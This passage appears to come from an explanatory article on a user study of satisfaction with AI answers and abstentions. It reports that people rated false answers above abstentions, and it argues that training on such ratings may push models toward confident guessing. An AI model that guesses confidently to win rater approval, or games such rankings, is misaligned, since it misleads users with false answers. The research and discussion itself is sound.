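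Participants rated their satisfaction with answers and abstentions on a five-point scale. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and true and false answers together scored about 1.9 points higher than abstentions. False answers therefore scored roughly 1.6 points higher than abstentions, even though participants rated them as less accurate than true answers.

Explaining an abstention made users more satisfied with it when abstentions were rare. When the system abstained in two of 18 replies, adding that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained in four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Overall ratings of the system hardly differed between groups, so users may resent a particular "I can't answer that" without thinking worse of the product.

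Participants did not trust a system's remaining answers more when it sometimes abstained. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people don't automatically see caution as discernment. But the researchers rotated the abstentions across questions regardless of difficulty, and exactly half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so participants were right not to trust the cautious systems more. It is still unclear whether people would notice a model that abstained on the questions it would have got wrong. The study also left out obscure topics, where abstaining is most often warranted.

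The preference for any answer over none could affect the models, because developers train them on human rankings. If raters rank a confident guess above an admission of ignorance, training will favour guessing for the same reason that accuracy-only benchmarks do. The strength of this effect depends on the raters. Nahar and colleagues' participants judged accuracy by impression, but a developer can pay people to check the facts first.
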